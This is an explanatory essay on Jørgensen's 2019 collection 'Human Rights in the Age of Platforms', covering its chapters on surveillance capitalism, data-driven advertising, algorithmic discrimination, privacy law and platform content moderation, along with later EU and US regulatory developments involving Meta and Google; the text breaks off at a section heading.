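# Human Rights in the Age of Platforms: Rikke Frank Jørgensen's 2019 collection, its arguments and its reception

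## What is the book, and what problem does it address?

*Human Rights in the Age of Platforms*, edited by Rikke Frank Jørgensen, is a collection of eleven scholarly chapters about privacy and freedom of expression on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Google Search. MIT Press published it in October 2019, in print and as a free download. The book addresses the problem that human rights treaties bind states, while private companies now decide much of what people can say and find online and what they can keep private. A user cannot bring a complaint against a company to the European Court of Human Rights.

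*Human Rights and Private Actors in the Online Domain*, a 2018 chapter that Jørgensen wrote for another volume, illustrates the problem with Twitter. If Twitter deletes a post for breaking the company's own rules, the deletion does not trigger international human rights law. If a government owned Twitter, the same deletion would affect the user in the same way, but it would have to pass a three-part test. A clear and accessible law must provide for it, it must serve a purpose allowed by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the main UN treaty on freedoms such as speech and privacy), and it must be necessary, with no milder measure available.

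### State duties and company responsibilities

The treaties do reach companies indirectly. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explained how in General Comment 31 (2004). The Covenant binds states and has no direct force between private parties. But a state fully meets its obligations only if it also protects people against private persons and companies whose acts would impair their rights. A state that permits such harm, or fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, punish, investigate or redress it, may itself be violating the Covenant. Lawyers call this duty to act a positive obligation. With freedom of expression, for instance, the state must pass the laws that make a free press possible as well as refrain from censorship.

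How much a government must do under this duty is much less clear. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describe the duty as a standard of conduct. Under this standard, a state is responsible for failing to take appropriate steps, but not for every abuse that a company commits, and it has wide discretion in choosing those steps.

The book also relies heavily on the Guiding Principles. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011, drew them up, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They have three parts. States must protect people from abuse by third parties, including businesses. Companies should respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and address any harm they are involved in. Victims need access to an effective remedy, such as an apology,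 compensation, a fine or an injunction.

The Principles deliberately use "must" for states and "should" for companies. The part about states restates existing law, while the part about companies is soft law, a standard of expected behaviour that no court enforces. The Principles create no new obligations under international law. Companies' responsibility still covers firms of every size and all internationally recognised rights, even where a government neglects its own duties.

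Under the Principles, a company should above all carry out human rights due diligence. It assesses the harm it does or might do to people's rights, including harm it is connected to through its business partners. It then acts on the findings, tracks whether the response works, and tells the public what it has done. Unlike ordinary corporate risk management, which deals with risks to the company, due diligence deals with risks to other people. It should begin early, before a product launch or a change of policy, and involve talking to the people the decision may affect. A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe. A platform doing due diligence would, for example, find out how a new ranking system affects users' access to information before switching it on.

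Jørgensen doubts that the scheme fits platforms neatly. The usual case has a fairly clear violation and violator, such as a company that treats its workers badly. Besides workers, platforms have billions of users, and their everyday business of collecting data and ranking and removing posts determines how freely those users can speak and how much privacy they have. She also reports the standard complaints that companies have been slow to adopt the Principles, and that the Principles achieve little and are not binding.

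Governments have often left the details to the companies. Under self-regulation, a company writes, applies and enforces its own rules without public intervention. Under co-regulation, public authorities hand over some or all of the work of applying and enforcing norms, and the company takes it on voluntarily. The EU has used both against illegal content online for about two decades, and Jørgensen judges that it has largely done so without acknowledging the human rights questions this raises. She concedes that the line between the two blurs in practice, as it does in her own introduction. She describes the EU's effort against hate speech there as self-regulation, but calls Google and Facebook co-regulators when summarising her chapter on them. The label matters less than whether a human rights test applies. The three-part test applies if a ministry orders a platform to delete a post, but it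 is far from obvious that any test does if the platform deletes it under a code of conduct that the ministry encouraged.

### How the book came about

Jørgensen has worked on the subject in government and activism as well as scholarship. She worked on IT policy and strategy in two Danish ministries between 1995 and 2000, joined the Danish Institute for Human Rights in 2001 and took a doctorate at Roskilde University in 2012, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2022). At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in 2003 and 2005, she was a human rights expert in the Danish delegation and also co-coordinated the civil society groups' Human Rights Caucus. She edited *Human Rights in the Global Information Society* (2006), and in *Framing the Net* (2013) she examined four ways of picturing the internet (as infrastructure, public sphere, new medium and culture) and what each implies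 for human rights. Since the 2019 collection, she has joined the Danish government's expert group on tech giants and the Danish Data Ethics Council, according to her institute profile.

The idea for the collection dates from 2016. In January 2017 the contributors met at the institute in Copenhagen, shared first drafts and worked out the book's direction. The Danish Council for Independent Research and Knowledge Unlatched, which pools money from libraries to make books free to read, paid for the open-access edition. Jørgensen hoped it would reach human rights practitioners as well as scholars.

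Jørgensen chose the thirteen authors to bring together two groups who seldom read each other's work. Media scholars had written a lot about the power of platforms, but they mostly referred to human rights loosely, without discussing the treaties and institutions. Much of the writing on digital rights was about state censorship and surveillance. The chapters fall into three parts.

Part I, Datafication (the turning of aspects of life into data that can create value):

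1. Shoshana Zuboff, "We Make Them Dance": surveillance capitalism, her name for an economy that profits from predicting and shaping behaviour.
2. Mikkel Flyverbom and Glen Whelan, "Digital Transformations, Informed Realities, and Human Conduct": how the information people rely on steers their choices.
3. Anja Bechmann, "Data as Humans": machine learning and discrimination.
4. Jens-Erik Mai, "Situating Personal Information": why privacy needs to mean more than control over one's data.

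Part II, Platforms:

5. Fernando Bermejo, "Online Advertising as a Shaper of Public Communication": a history of the advertising model.
6. Jillian C. York and Ethan Zuckerman, "Moderating the Public Sphere": how platforms control what users publish and see.
7. Rikke Frank Jørgensen, "Rights Talk": how staff at Google and Facebook talk about human rights.

Part III, Regulation:

8. Agnès Callamard, "The Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Actors": what international law expects of companies and other private bodies.
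9. Tarlach McGonagle, "The Council of Europe and Internet Intermediaries": how the European Court of Human Rights and its parent organisation have responded.
10. Joris van Hoboken, "The Privacy Disconnect": where privacy law falls short.
11. Molly K. Land, "Regulating Private Harms Online": a human rights approach to regulating content.

Several contributors have worked outside universities. York is at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and Callamard ran the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 for nine years. Van Hoboken discloses in his biographical note that Microsoft supports his chair in Brussels.

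### Jørgensen's argument

Jørgensen starts with how platforms make money. She borrows from the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie the idea that they follow a double logic of public participation and commercial interest. Newspapers also combined the two, but they were governed by media law and fairly settled expectations, and much of civic life took place outside them. On the social web, her term for online services built to support social interaction, the company hosts the conversation and also collects data from every search, post and quarrel to help sell advertising. The commercial interest shapes the design, so that users can have a list of friends but not a list of enemies. Users also can't object that material is missing if they had no way to discover it. In *New book*, the Danish Institute for Human Rights' announcement of the volume, Jørgensen said that commercial criteria determine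 how companies define and enforce people's rights on platforms.

Officials commonly say that human rights apply online as they do offline. Jørgensen objects that this overlooks who owns the online spaces. Where companies own them, people can enjoy their rights only to the extent that the state has written those rights into rules for companies, or that the companies choose to carry out due diligence. Europe has such rules for privacy, since the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers companies as well as public bodies. But in her 2018 chapter, Jørgensen found no regulation in the United States or Europe that protected freedom of expression against a platform's own decisions about content.

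The slogan is still literally true, but it gives platform users very little. A café owner can throw out a customer for his opinions without breaching any treaty, and a website's owner can do the same to a user. The customer can still argue in the street, where the state owes him protection, whereas the internet, as Jørgensen wrote in 2018, has no public streets.

She concludes that the companies work in a "gray zone", where human rights law does not reach them, corporate social responsibility is voluntary, and no one has authoritatively settled what they owe their users. On the Human Rights Committee's reading, it is reasonably clear that the Covenant does not bind companies directly. It is less clear how far a state must go in regulating them. Jørgensen has good reason to leave both questions open, because Land argues later in the book that international law does impose some duties on private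 actors directly.

Jørgensen reports a dispute over whether the companies are monopolies and whether that would matter. Critics such as the writer Jonathan Taplin held that their size and market share made them effectively monopolies, too powerful to serve the public interest, and wanted governments to regulate them like electricity companies. Others answered that Google and its peers are far from supplying the whole market, and that even a natural monopoly (a firm that can supply a market more cheaply than several could) is an economic worry only if it is inefficient. Jørgensen does not take sides, and her treatment is thin. She cites only one *Forbes* column for the reply to the critics, and she uses a dictionary definition of monopoly, complete control that leaves others no share, which hardly any company would meet.

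American judges apply a less demanding standard. Two have since ruled, in separate cases, that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and in advertising technology. Neither broke the company up, as Vaheesan complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026). The Department of Justice (2026) still counts the advertising case as a success because the court ordered Google to integrate its products closely with those of its rivals. In October 2026 Google was pressing an appeals court to reverse the search ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Jørgensen had kept market power and human rights somewhat apart, but Amnesty International's *Breaking up with Big Tech* (2025) makes a human rights case for tackling the companies' dominance.

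Sandra Braman, who edits the series in which the book appears, argues in her preface that users may lack a choice even without a monopoly. People have long been able to sign away constitutional rights by contract. A telephone company employee, for example, might agree to stay out of public political debate, and historically the law tolerated this when there were plenty of comparable jobs elsewhere. Online, Braman argues, the alternatives disappeared because the contracts became alike. By the turn of the century, comparisons of terms of service (the contracts that users accept by clicking) showed them converging across providers in ways that damaged civil liberties. They were typically vague and overbroad, faults for which an American court could strike down a statute. A user who disliked one contract had, in effect, no alternative. Braman's evidence predates Facebook, and a newer comparison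 would be useful. But her argument does not depend on any one firm's market share, so the dispute over whether to call platforms monopolies cannot settle whether users have a choice.

Jørgensen acknowledges that the collection is limited by its mostly European and American cases, although she considers the problem global and points to the chapters by Callamard and by York and Zuckerman as the widest in range. This limit also affects the argument, because the advice that the state should legislate is more attractive where the state can be trusted to do so.

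### Kaye's two conditions for new laws

David Kaye, who wrote the foreword, had good reason to worry about that. He was then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, and he knew that repressive governments attach conditions to licences, block and slow down internet traffic, and favour their friends.

Kaye writes that from about 1990 to 2010 the dominant story was of private innovation breaking down barriers, helping dissenters organise protests and sexual minorities find health information. By the time he was writing, none of the recent books and reports on his shelf told a hopeful story about autonomy, expression, security or privacy online. He does not entirely share their pessimism, and remarks that people read these complaints about the internet on the internet. But he thinks the era of leaving the internet alone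 is ending, including in democracies, and that private companies will be central to what comes next, whether they govern spaces that billions visit or act as go-betweens for individuals and governments.

Kaye sets two conditions for the new laws. They must promote and protect everyone's rights, including the right to seek, receive and impart information across borders under Article 19 of the Covenant, and they must protect users and society as a whole from harms caused by the special features of the digital age. Each condition is easy enough to meet alone, but he grants that meeting both is hard. A law that makes platforms liable for illegal posts may reduce harm, but, as Jørgensen noted of existing liability rules, a company that fears liability will also take down lawful posts to be safe.

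## How does the business of collecting data and selling advertising affect human rights?

Advertising pays for most of the platforms in the book, and an advertisement is worth more when the company knows a lot about the person seeing it. Companies therefore always have a reason to collect data about everyone. The contributors agree on this but differ on how much power the data gives companies over people and which rights suffer. Privacy is an obvious concern, but Shoshana Zuboff worries more about people's ability to decide what they will do next, and Anja Bechmann worries more about discrimination.

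### How advertising came to depend on personal data

Fernando Bermejo begins his history well before the internet. He argues that how sellers make money from communication depends on what they can control. A theatre controls who enters, so it sells tickets. A publisher can't control who reads a book after it is sold, but it controls the copies, so it sells those. Nineteenth-century newspapers also sold copies, but increasingly they sold their readers' attention to advertisers as well. Publishers had an interest in exaggerating their circulation and advertisers in doubting it, so independent bureaus began auditing the figures in the early twentieth century.

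Broadcasters had no copies to count, and anyone with a receiver could pick up the signal without the station knowing. Commercial radio and television needed sampling theory, telephone surveys and meters before they could credibly sell an audience. Firms such as Nielsen then estimated how many people in an area had watched a programme, for how long, and roughly what sort of people they were. The programme attracted the audience, and advertisers bought the attention of a group whose members they could not identify.

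In the 1990s the advertising industry tried to bring this system to the web and mostly failed. Rival firms produced competing audience figures, and there was so much advertising space that prices fell. More important in the end, the web, unlike a newspaper, delivers an article and the advertisement beside it separately. Two people can read the same article and see different advertisements, so advertisers no longer had to buy the whole audience.

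Suppose a woman searches Google for running shoes. Google compares her words with the keywords that advertisers have bid on, and shows her an advertisement for a shoe shop. She clicks on it. The shop's page contains code from an advertising company, which stores a cookie (a small file with an identifying number) in her browser. Without a marker like this, the company could not tell that two visits came from the same person, because web page requests are otherwise handled separately. The next day she opens a news site that carries the same company's code. The company uses the number to look up its records on her, guesses what else a runner might buy, and shows her an advertisement for a sports watch. Her neighbour, reading the same article, sees an advertisement for a sofa. If she is logged in to an account, the company can also connect her laptop with her phone and add the phone's location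 to its records.

The first advertisement reached someone who had just typed in what she wanted. Search advertising made Google rich, but Bermejo points out that it is poor at creating demand, which had been a large part of what advertising did in the mass media. The advertisement for the sports watch appealed to a wish she had never expressed. To find such wishes, a company needs records of behaviour in general. The more people and websites it can follow, the better it serves advertisers, which favours a few very large firms.

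Bermejo grants that much of what people use online might not exist without advertising. But users cannot bargain over the data they give up in return, and he doubts that paid services would solve the problem. The people who can afford to pay are the ones advertisers most want to reach, so companies have little reason to give them up as an audience.

### Zuboff's surveillance capitalism

Zuboff argues that Google discovered how to sell predictions of human behaviour, and that advertising was only the first use for them, much as cars were the first use for mass production.

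Zuboff begins with Google's search logs. At first the company used them only to improve its search engine, so users got back the value they created as better results. After the dot-com crash of 2001, investors wanted revenue, and Google began to use the logs to match advertisements to users. Zuboff calls data beyond what a company needs to improve its service "behavioural surplus". Google's first public sale of shares, in 2004, revealed that its revenue had grown by 3,590 percent in less than four years.

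Companies turn the surplus into predictions and sell them to businesses that profit from knowing what people will do. Zuboff compares the users of free services to a forest that someone else is logging, and rejects the common claim that they are the product. Competition drives companies to collect more data, and more kinds of it, from streets, homes and bodies as well as screens. Her examples include a study of 211 Android diabetes apps, 81 percent of which had no privacy policy. The study found that 76 percent of the apps without a policy shared sensitive information with third parties, and 79 percent of those with one shared users' data.

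The most important step in Zuboff's argument is that the surest way to predict what people will do is to get them to do it. Her examples include *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that steered players towards restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits, and systems that shut down a car's engine when the driver is late with an insurance payment. Between 2012 and 2015 she interviewed 52 data scientists from 19 companies, mostly in Silicon Valley. One developer told her that his trade was learning to write the music and then "let the music make them dance", a phrase that gave the chapter its title.

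Zuboff calls the resulting power "instrumentarian". It uses a network of connected devices to monitor, predict and modify people's behaviour for someone else's profit. She thinks that comparing Google and Facebook to Big Brother, as their critics often do, makes the danger harder to see. Totalitarian regimes used terror to change what people believed and demanded their loyalty, whereas companies with instrumentarian power work without violence and are indifferent to belief. They don't care why someone walks into a restaurant, or what she thinks of them, as long as she goes in and leaves data behind.

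Zuboff thinks that this business takes two things from people. The first is the choice of what to disclose. In her view, the right to decide what stays secret has moved from many people to a few highly secretive companies, so she objects to the usual complaint that privacy is eroding. The second is what she calls the "right to the future tense", the ability to form a plan or make a promise and carry it out by one's own will. She derives it from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote of a "right to have rights", meaning membership of a community in which one's opinions and actions count. From another philosopher, John Searle, she takes the idea that people formulate a right only when something threatens what they had taken for granted, which is why no one has declared a right to breathe. Companies now profit from making behaviour predictable, and free choice interferes with this, so Zuboff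 concludes that the capacity to choose now needs formal protection, as speech once did.

No human rights treaty contains a right to the future tense. A lawyer who wanted to rely on it would have to argue from the right to privacy or freedom of thought, and show that the interference is real.

### How much control do the predictions give?

Zuboff's evidence that companies collect data without people's knowledge is strong. Her argument is weakest when she claims that they can control behaviour, because the evidence comes largely from people who build or promote the technology and have every reason to exaggerate what it can do. When a research director at the consultancy Gartner speaks of "guaranteed outcomes", he is making a business forecast. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told Zuboff that changing the actions of "just 5%" of people would still be an achievement, which is far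 short of total control.

She also cites a Facebook experiment, published in 2014, on whether emotions spread through the news feed. The researchers altered the feeds of about 689,000 users and found a tiny effect. When they removed some of the positive posts, the share of positive words in what those users wrote fell by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Other chapters give more reasons to doubt these predictions. Jens-Erik Mai describes Shannon, a career counsellor in her forties who blogged about Taylor Swift and then began to see Facebook advertisements for products aimed at younger people. Bechmann notes that users often deliberately give Facebook false details about themselves. Companies have grown rich on guesses like these because an advertiser who buys millions of them only needs to do somewhat better than chance. Google's revenue therefore doesn't prove that its predictions are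 nearly certain.

Zuboff claims that companies are taking over people's power to determine their own futures, but for that to be true, their attempts at manipulation would have to succeed far more often than her evidence shows. Still, small effects add up. Five percent of a national chain's customers is a lot of people, and smaller margins have decided elections. Secretly trying to get around someone's judgment is also wrong even when it fails, which is enough to make hidden manipulation a human rights concern.

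Mikkel Flyverbom and Glen Whelan make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. People choose freely online, but from options that someone else has arranged, much as a road system steers drivers towards certain places and routes. They call this arrangement an "informed reality" and describe three types. Experts create the first by publishing reviews and essays. Customers create the second through star ratings, and in a 2017 survey that the chapter cites, 49 percent of consumers wanted at least four stars before they would use a business. Software creates the third. Every Monday, for example, Spotify gives each user a list of thirty songs based on listeners' behaviour, written text and the sound of the recordings. Readers can usually tell who wrote a review, but even specialists in machine learning may be unable to explain why a system recommended something.

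Flyverbom and Whelan doubt that breaking up the big companies would solve this, since a smaller platform would steer its users too. They also think people who understand the steering and still want the service should be free to use it. Zuboff would answer that people can't opt out of something they depend on every day and can't detect. She is right about hidden tracking, but a list of recommended songs is visible, and a human rights argument that treats the two alike will persuade few people who enjoy the recommendations.

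### Discrimination when data stands in for people

Bechmann asks what happens when a company or public authority treats data as if it were the people it came from. She studied everything that 1,000 Danes had privately posted on Facebook over eight years (status updates, links and photos) and found that the amount varied greatly, especially with age. People who mostly read and seldom post leave little data. If an authority used such data to plan public services, it would know a great deal about some citizens and almost nothing about others, however large the dataset.

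Machine learning adds further problems because systems learn to recognise patterns from examples, known as training data, which can contain old prejudices. Bechmann cites a study in which software had learned to associate women with words such as "housewife", and a case in which Google's software labelled black people as gorillas. Her own laboratory tested an image-recognition system trained on ImageNet, a large database of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes, on photos from social media. It did much worse than human sorters. For instance, it mistook white leisure clothes for business attire, presumably because the training pictures included health workers in similar-looking uniforms.

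Developers also decide who is visible when they set how different two people must be for software to put them in separate groups. A coarse setting hides small minorities within the majority, while a fine one makes them stand out, which may expose them to an insurer or an authoritarian government. Bechmann doubts that publishing the algorithm would help much, because the discrimination arises when someone applies it to particular data. She wants developers to document how well their data represents the population and how they have treated minorities and unusual cases.

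Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, so the clothing error is dated. The Danish finding is less dated, because a more capable system still has no information about people who leave no data. Her chapter gives no case in which a biased dataset led to a decision that harmed an identifiable person, so it shows a serious risk of discrimination more than actual discrimination.

In an interview with the Association for Progressive Communications soon after the book came out, Jørgensen named discrimination by AI and automated decisions among the areas most urgently in need of research. She was especially concerned about public authorities, because everyone depends on them for basic rights. She said that any law or policy that relies on automated decisions should first undergo a human rights impact assessment. Her institute was then examining several cases in which Danish authorities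 used profiling to make or support decisions. Human rights law applies more clearly to public authorities than to platforms, because the treaties bind public authorities directly.

### Why control over one's data is not enough

Most writing on privacy follows the American scholar Alan Westin, who in 1967 defined privacy as people's claim to determine when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Mai thinks this definition no longer fits, because companies now produce much of what they know about people. His main example is the American retailer Target, which the *New York Times* reported on in 2012. Target found that purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and mineral supplements, indicated that a customer was probably pregnant, and it could estimate the due date. A father complained to a shop that his daughter was receiving coupons for baby products.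 She had in a sense controlled her shopping history, since she gave it to Target in return for discounts, but she had no control over the conclusion Target drew from it and probably didn't know about it.

Mai explains the mistake with a distinction from the philosopher Paul Grice. Certain spots mean measles, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean it. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but only by convention, and they still mean it if the conductor is wrong. Companies tend to treat data like the spots when it is more like the bell. An analytics firm may classify a visitor to CNN's website as male, then change the classification after the person visits a few other sites. Mai concludes that privacy should cover how companies interpret data and what they do with the results.

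Joris van Hoboken describes and rejects the proposal that the law should stop restricting the collection of data and regulate its use instead, although Mai cites his chapter for that position. Supporters of the proposal say that collection is now unavoidable and that society would lose too much by limiting it. Van Hoboken answers that European law protects people from the moment of collection, that leaks and misuse give them good reason to worry about data that no one has yet used, and that the proposal comes close to deregulation. His argument is stronger, since Target could not have inferred a pregnancy from purchases it had never recorded.

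Van Hoboken argues that privacy law covers in detail how organisations handle each person's data but largely misses the power that comes from holding everyone's. Consent is his main example of the problem. Few people have time to read privacy policies, and the services keep changing. A news site may use other companies' software for its maps, payments, logins and comments, so a single visit involves several firms, and it is often unclear which of them is responsible for a breach. Even perfect consent would cover only a person's own data, and a company can infer a good deal about someone from data about others. Yet the EU, he writes, "doubled down" on consent in the GDPR. He wants the law to address whether companies accumulate and use such power fairly, although he says little about what rules would follow.

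### Meta and the European rules on advertising

The EU's GDPR offers several legal grounds for using personal data besides consent. A company may argue, for example, that it needs the data to provide the service, or that it has a legitimate interest which outweighs the user's. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had to obtain consent before targeting advertisements. The ruling led Meta, in November that year, to let European users choose between agreeing to the use of their data and paying a monthly fee for a version without advertisements, an offer Bermejo had thought a company would be reluctant to make.

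The European Commission objected under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers". Fortune (2024) reported the Commission's preliminary view, reached in July 2024, that users could not freely consent to Meta combining their data from services such as Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, because Meta offered no equivalent service that used less of their data. Meta replied that its model followed the court's ruling and complied with the Act. The Commission confirmed its view in April 2025 and fined Meta €200 million, according to Digital Policy Alert. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the decision covered only March to November 2024 because Meta had changed its offer by that November.

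The new offer was a free version with "less personalized" advertisements. Fortune (2024) reported that some of these filled the screen for a few seconds and were unskippable, and that Meta warned people would find them less interesting. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) objected that Meta presented this option late in the sequence of screens and described it in unclear and slanted language. Facing the threat of further penalties, Meta made minor changes in June 2025 and promised more in December. The European Commission (2025) announced that from January 2026 users would be able to choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for a more limited kind. The paid subscription remained, and heise online's *DMA* noted that neither side had published technical details.

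The European Commission has continued to press Meta over its advertising, but its preliminary finding of December 2026 concerns scams rather than consent (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Van Hoboken was too pessimistic in one respect. The Digital Markets Act singles out companies for their market position, and the Commission used it against the pooling of data across services, which is one way a company builds the power he describes. Users have also benefited, because they no longer have to choose between paying and handing over everything. But the remedy is still a consent screen. The current version came after more than two years of dispute, and each user must still decide alone, from a description that Meta writes, how much of her data the company may use.

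## How do platforms control speech, and how do their staff talk about rights?

A platform funded by advertising needs people to keep posting, but it must also stop offensive posts from driving other users away. Jillian York and Ethan Zuckerman, who had both worked on this problem, explain how companies manage it. Zuckerman was an early employee of Tripod, a 1990s web-hosting service, and set up much of its content moderation. York co-founded Onlinecensorship.org, which collects reports from users about platforms taking down their posts or accounts.

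York and Zuckerman divide a platform's power into hard control, its authority over what people may publish, and soft control, its authority over what they are likely to see. A platform uses hard control when it deletes a post, and soft control when it ranks a post so low that hardly anyone sees it. Users usually notice when a platform deletes their post, but they may never find out that it ranked one low, and so have nothing to appeal against.

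The legal scholar Sander, in *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* (2020), quotes York and Zuckerman's terms in a footnote when he divides the work of platforms into deciding what to allow and organising what each user sees. He cites Tarleton Gillespie first for the same division, so York and Zuckerman contributed a useful pair of names more than a new theory.

### The American laws behind content moderation

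Before 1998 it was unclear whether a company that hosted users' pages was liable when a user posted copyrighted material. That year Congress added section 512 to American copyright law, which protects the host if it follows a set procedure. A record company that finds its song on a user's page notifies the host, which must promptly take the song down and tell the user. If the user objects, the host puts the song back unless the record company sues. York and Zuckerman's summary leaves out the prompt removal, which matters for free expression because a complaint alone can get a lawful post taken down. A host that knows about an infringement and does nothing loses its protection, so for years companies preferred to know as little as possible about what their users posted.

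Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act covers most other content. It treats platforms as hosts, not publishers, so a person defamed in a Facebook post can generally sue its author but not Facebook. It also lets a platform remove material that the US Constitution would stop the government from banning, such as lawful nudity. York and Zuckerman say this protection has allowed free expression to flourish online, but they point out that American law gives companies neither a duty nor an incentive to uphold free expression.

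### Hard control

If someone repeatedly posts nude pictures on Facebook, the company removes the posts, imposes longer and longer bans, and may eventually close the account. During a ban, the user can't post, send private messages or run their pages. Most platforms rely on users to flag forbidden posts, and low-paid reviewers, often at outside firms, then decide what to remove.

Platforms moderate content partly with software. When staff remove an image of child sexual abuse, for example, they store a hash, a digital signature computed from the image. If anyone later tries to upload a matching image, the software blocks it before it appears. A hash can only catch an image that someone has already judged, and it contains no information about who is posting the image or why. Sander describes how Facebook has gone further with terrorism. Its software scores posts for signs of support for groups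 such as al-Qaeda, deletes those for which its estimated accuracy is higher than that of human reviewers, and puts the highest-scoring of the rest at the front of the reviewers' queue.

The best-known failure in the chapter is Facebook's removal of *The Terror of War* from a Norwegian news editor's page in 2016. The Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph shows nine-year-old Kim Phúc running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. York and Zuckerman could not tell whether software or a person had caught it. After protests from the newspaper *Aftenposten*, campaign groups and users, Facebook restored the picture and changed its policy. Most people whose posts disappear cannot attract the attention that a national newspaper can.

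People can also use the flagging system against their opponents. Between June and August 2014, Facebook removed more than a hundred accounts belonging to Vietnamese activists after a campaign of malicious reports, which the activists blamed on their government. Groups that do this often accuse their targets of using a false name or being under thirteen, because Facebook then demands proof of identity. Others allege something so serious that the platform suspends the account at once. This method lets a government get accounts removed without blocking the website or sending the company a legal order, and the removals look like ordinary enforcement of the company's rules.

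### Soft control and harassment

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown, an unarmed black eighteen-year-old. Twitter filled with news of the protests that followed, while Facebook was full of the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people tipped iced water over their heads to raise money to treat a fatal nerve disease. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suspected that the difference came from how each site chose what to show. Twitter at that time mostly showed people all the posts from accounts they followed. Facebook selected posts it expected them to like and favoured those their friends had reacted to. This suited the challenge, which invited friends to join in through comments.

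The case illustrates soft control well, but it doesn't prove that Facebook's ranking buried the protests. York and Zuckerman mention that Twitter was disproportionately popular with African Americans, so its users may simply have posted more about Ferguson. Facebook had the data to settle the question, but outside researchers who probed its feed with automated queries risked prosecution under American computer crime law. York and Zuckerman admit that algorithmic censorship has become a major worry partly because no one can check whether the worry is justified. The contrast between the two services has also faded, since Twitter, now called X, ranks its default feed too.

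Users can also silence each other through harassment. York and Zuckerman's chapter cites a 2016 survey of American internet users in which 47 percent had experienced online harassment or abuse, and 27 percent had held back from posting for fear of it. The chapter discusses harassment under soft control, which blurs its definition of the term, because harassers have no authority over what a platform shows. Harassment also complicates the chapter's complaint about hard control. To protect people who are afraid to post, a platform will have to delete other people's posts and suspend their accounts.

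York and Zuckerman mostly propose ways to make hard control fairer. They want companies to publish how much they remove under their own rules and to offer appeals that work. Frank La Rue, Kaye's predecessor as UN rapporteur, reported in 2011 that 88 percent of the terms of service he examined let a company close accounts without notice or any means of redress. Facebook announced appeals against the removal of posts only in April 2018. York and Zuckerman also want experienced moderators to help train the software and the public to have a say in decisions.

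They think none of this will mean much unless users can leave, so they support a right to move one's data to a competitor. They are also interested in decentralised networks such as Mastodon, where people can join or run a server whose rules suit them. But they concede a serious drawback. If a network stores posts so that no one can delete them, revenge pornography will be permanent too. The concession is notable because both authors say they flirt with free-speech absolutism.

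### Jørgensen's interviews at Google and Facebook

To learn how people inside the companies understood their power over speech and privacy, Jørgensen interviewed 21 current and former employees in 2015 and 2016, 13 from Google and 8 from Facebook. Most worked on policy, and some in technical or legal roles. She also analysed 20 public talks and testimonies and visited the companies' headquarters in the United States and Dublin. Her working paper *Negotiating boundaries* reports that getting access took personal contacts and persistence. Staff kept referring her to the same contact person, did not let her record the conversations, and treated internal procedures for removing content as confidential.

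The staff saw their companies as protectors of users against governments. When Jørgensen asked about threats to human rights, they all talked about governments that block services, demand users' data or try to control the platforms. "Censorship is against everything Facebook stands for," one said. None named the enforcement of their company's own rules as a threat. One Facebook employee accepted that removals affect the scope of expression but did not regard them as decisions about freedom of expression, explaining, "We take decisions on a specific product." Yet only a small minority of removals resulted from government requests. Facebook users were flagging more than a million posts a day, and Google reported removing 92 million YouTube videos in 2015 for breaking its terms of service.

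The same emphasis appeared in the Global Network Initiative, an alliance formed in 2008 that both companies had joined. Its standards covered how members should resist improper government demands but set no benchmarks for their other business practices. Ranking Digital Rights, a project that grades companies on their published policies, assessed both areas. In its first index, in 2015, Google scored 65 percent and Facebook 41 percent. By 2018 the project had found that Google was committed to assessing human rights risks when entering new markets, but had found no evidence that Google assessed the risks of enforcing its own terms of service. These findings support Jørgensen's conclusion better than her interviews do, because they don't depend on what employees chose to tell her.

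### The EU hate speech code

Staff were comfortable helping governments remove illegal content. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on a code of conduct that committed them to reviewing most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. They check a post first against their own rules, and only "where necessary" against the national laws that implement the EU's definition of hate speech.

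When a German user reports a Facebook post, Facebook deletes it if it breaks the company's own rules, without having to ask whether German law prohibits it. A lawful post can therefore disappear under a scheme meant for illegal speech, without any court or public authority having looked at it. The company's rules could draw fine distinctions. Those leaked from its Berlin office in 2016 barred users from writing that migrants are scum but allowed them to write that migrants are "so filthy". The law remains as a second step for posts that pass Facebook's rules, so Jørgensen goes slightly too far when she writes that companies apply their own standards rather than national law.

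Richard Allan, a senior Facebook policy executive, argued in 2013 that it was unrealistic to expect the police and the courts to step in whenever users had a dispute. Facebook was receiving a million reports a day, and he was plainly right about most of them. His argument justifies letting companies decide first, but it does not justify denying users an appeal.

The American lawyer Jeffrey Rosen went further and preferred the companies to governments, though he had earlier described them as having more power over speech than any king. In March 2016 he praised Monica Bickert of Facebook and Juniper Downs of Google for resisting pressure, especially from Europe, to take speech down. If someone had to make these decisions, he preferred them to a European government or an international body influenced by China and Russia. Many people living under repressive governments would agree with him. But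 he was praising two people, and users have no say in who replaces them or whether their employers change the rules.

The EU replaced the code in January 2025 with a revised version linked to the Digital Services Act. Companies that signed it commit to reviewing at least two-thirds of notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. A company can meet this target and still make the wrong decision about a post.

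### Privacy as user control

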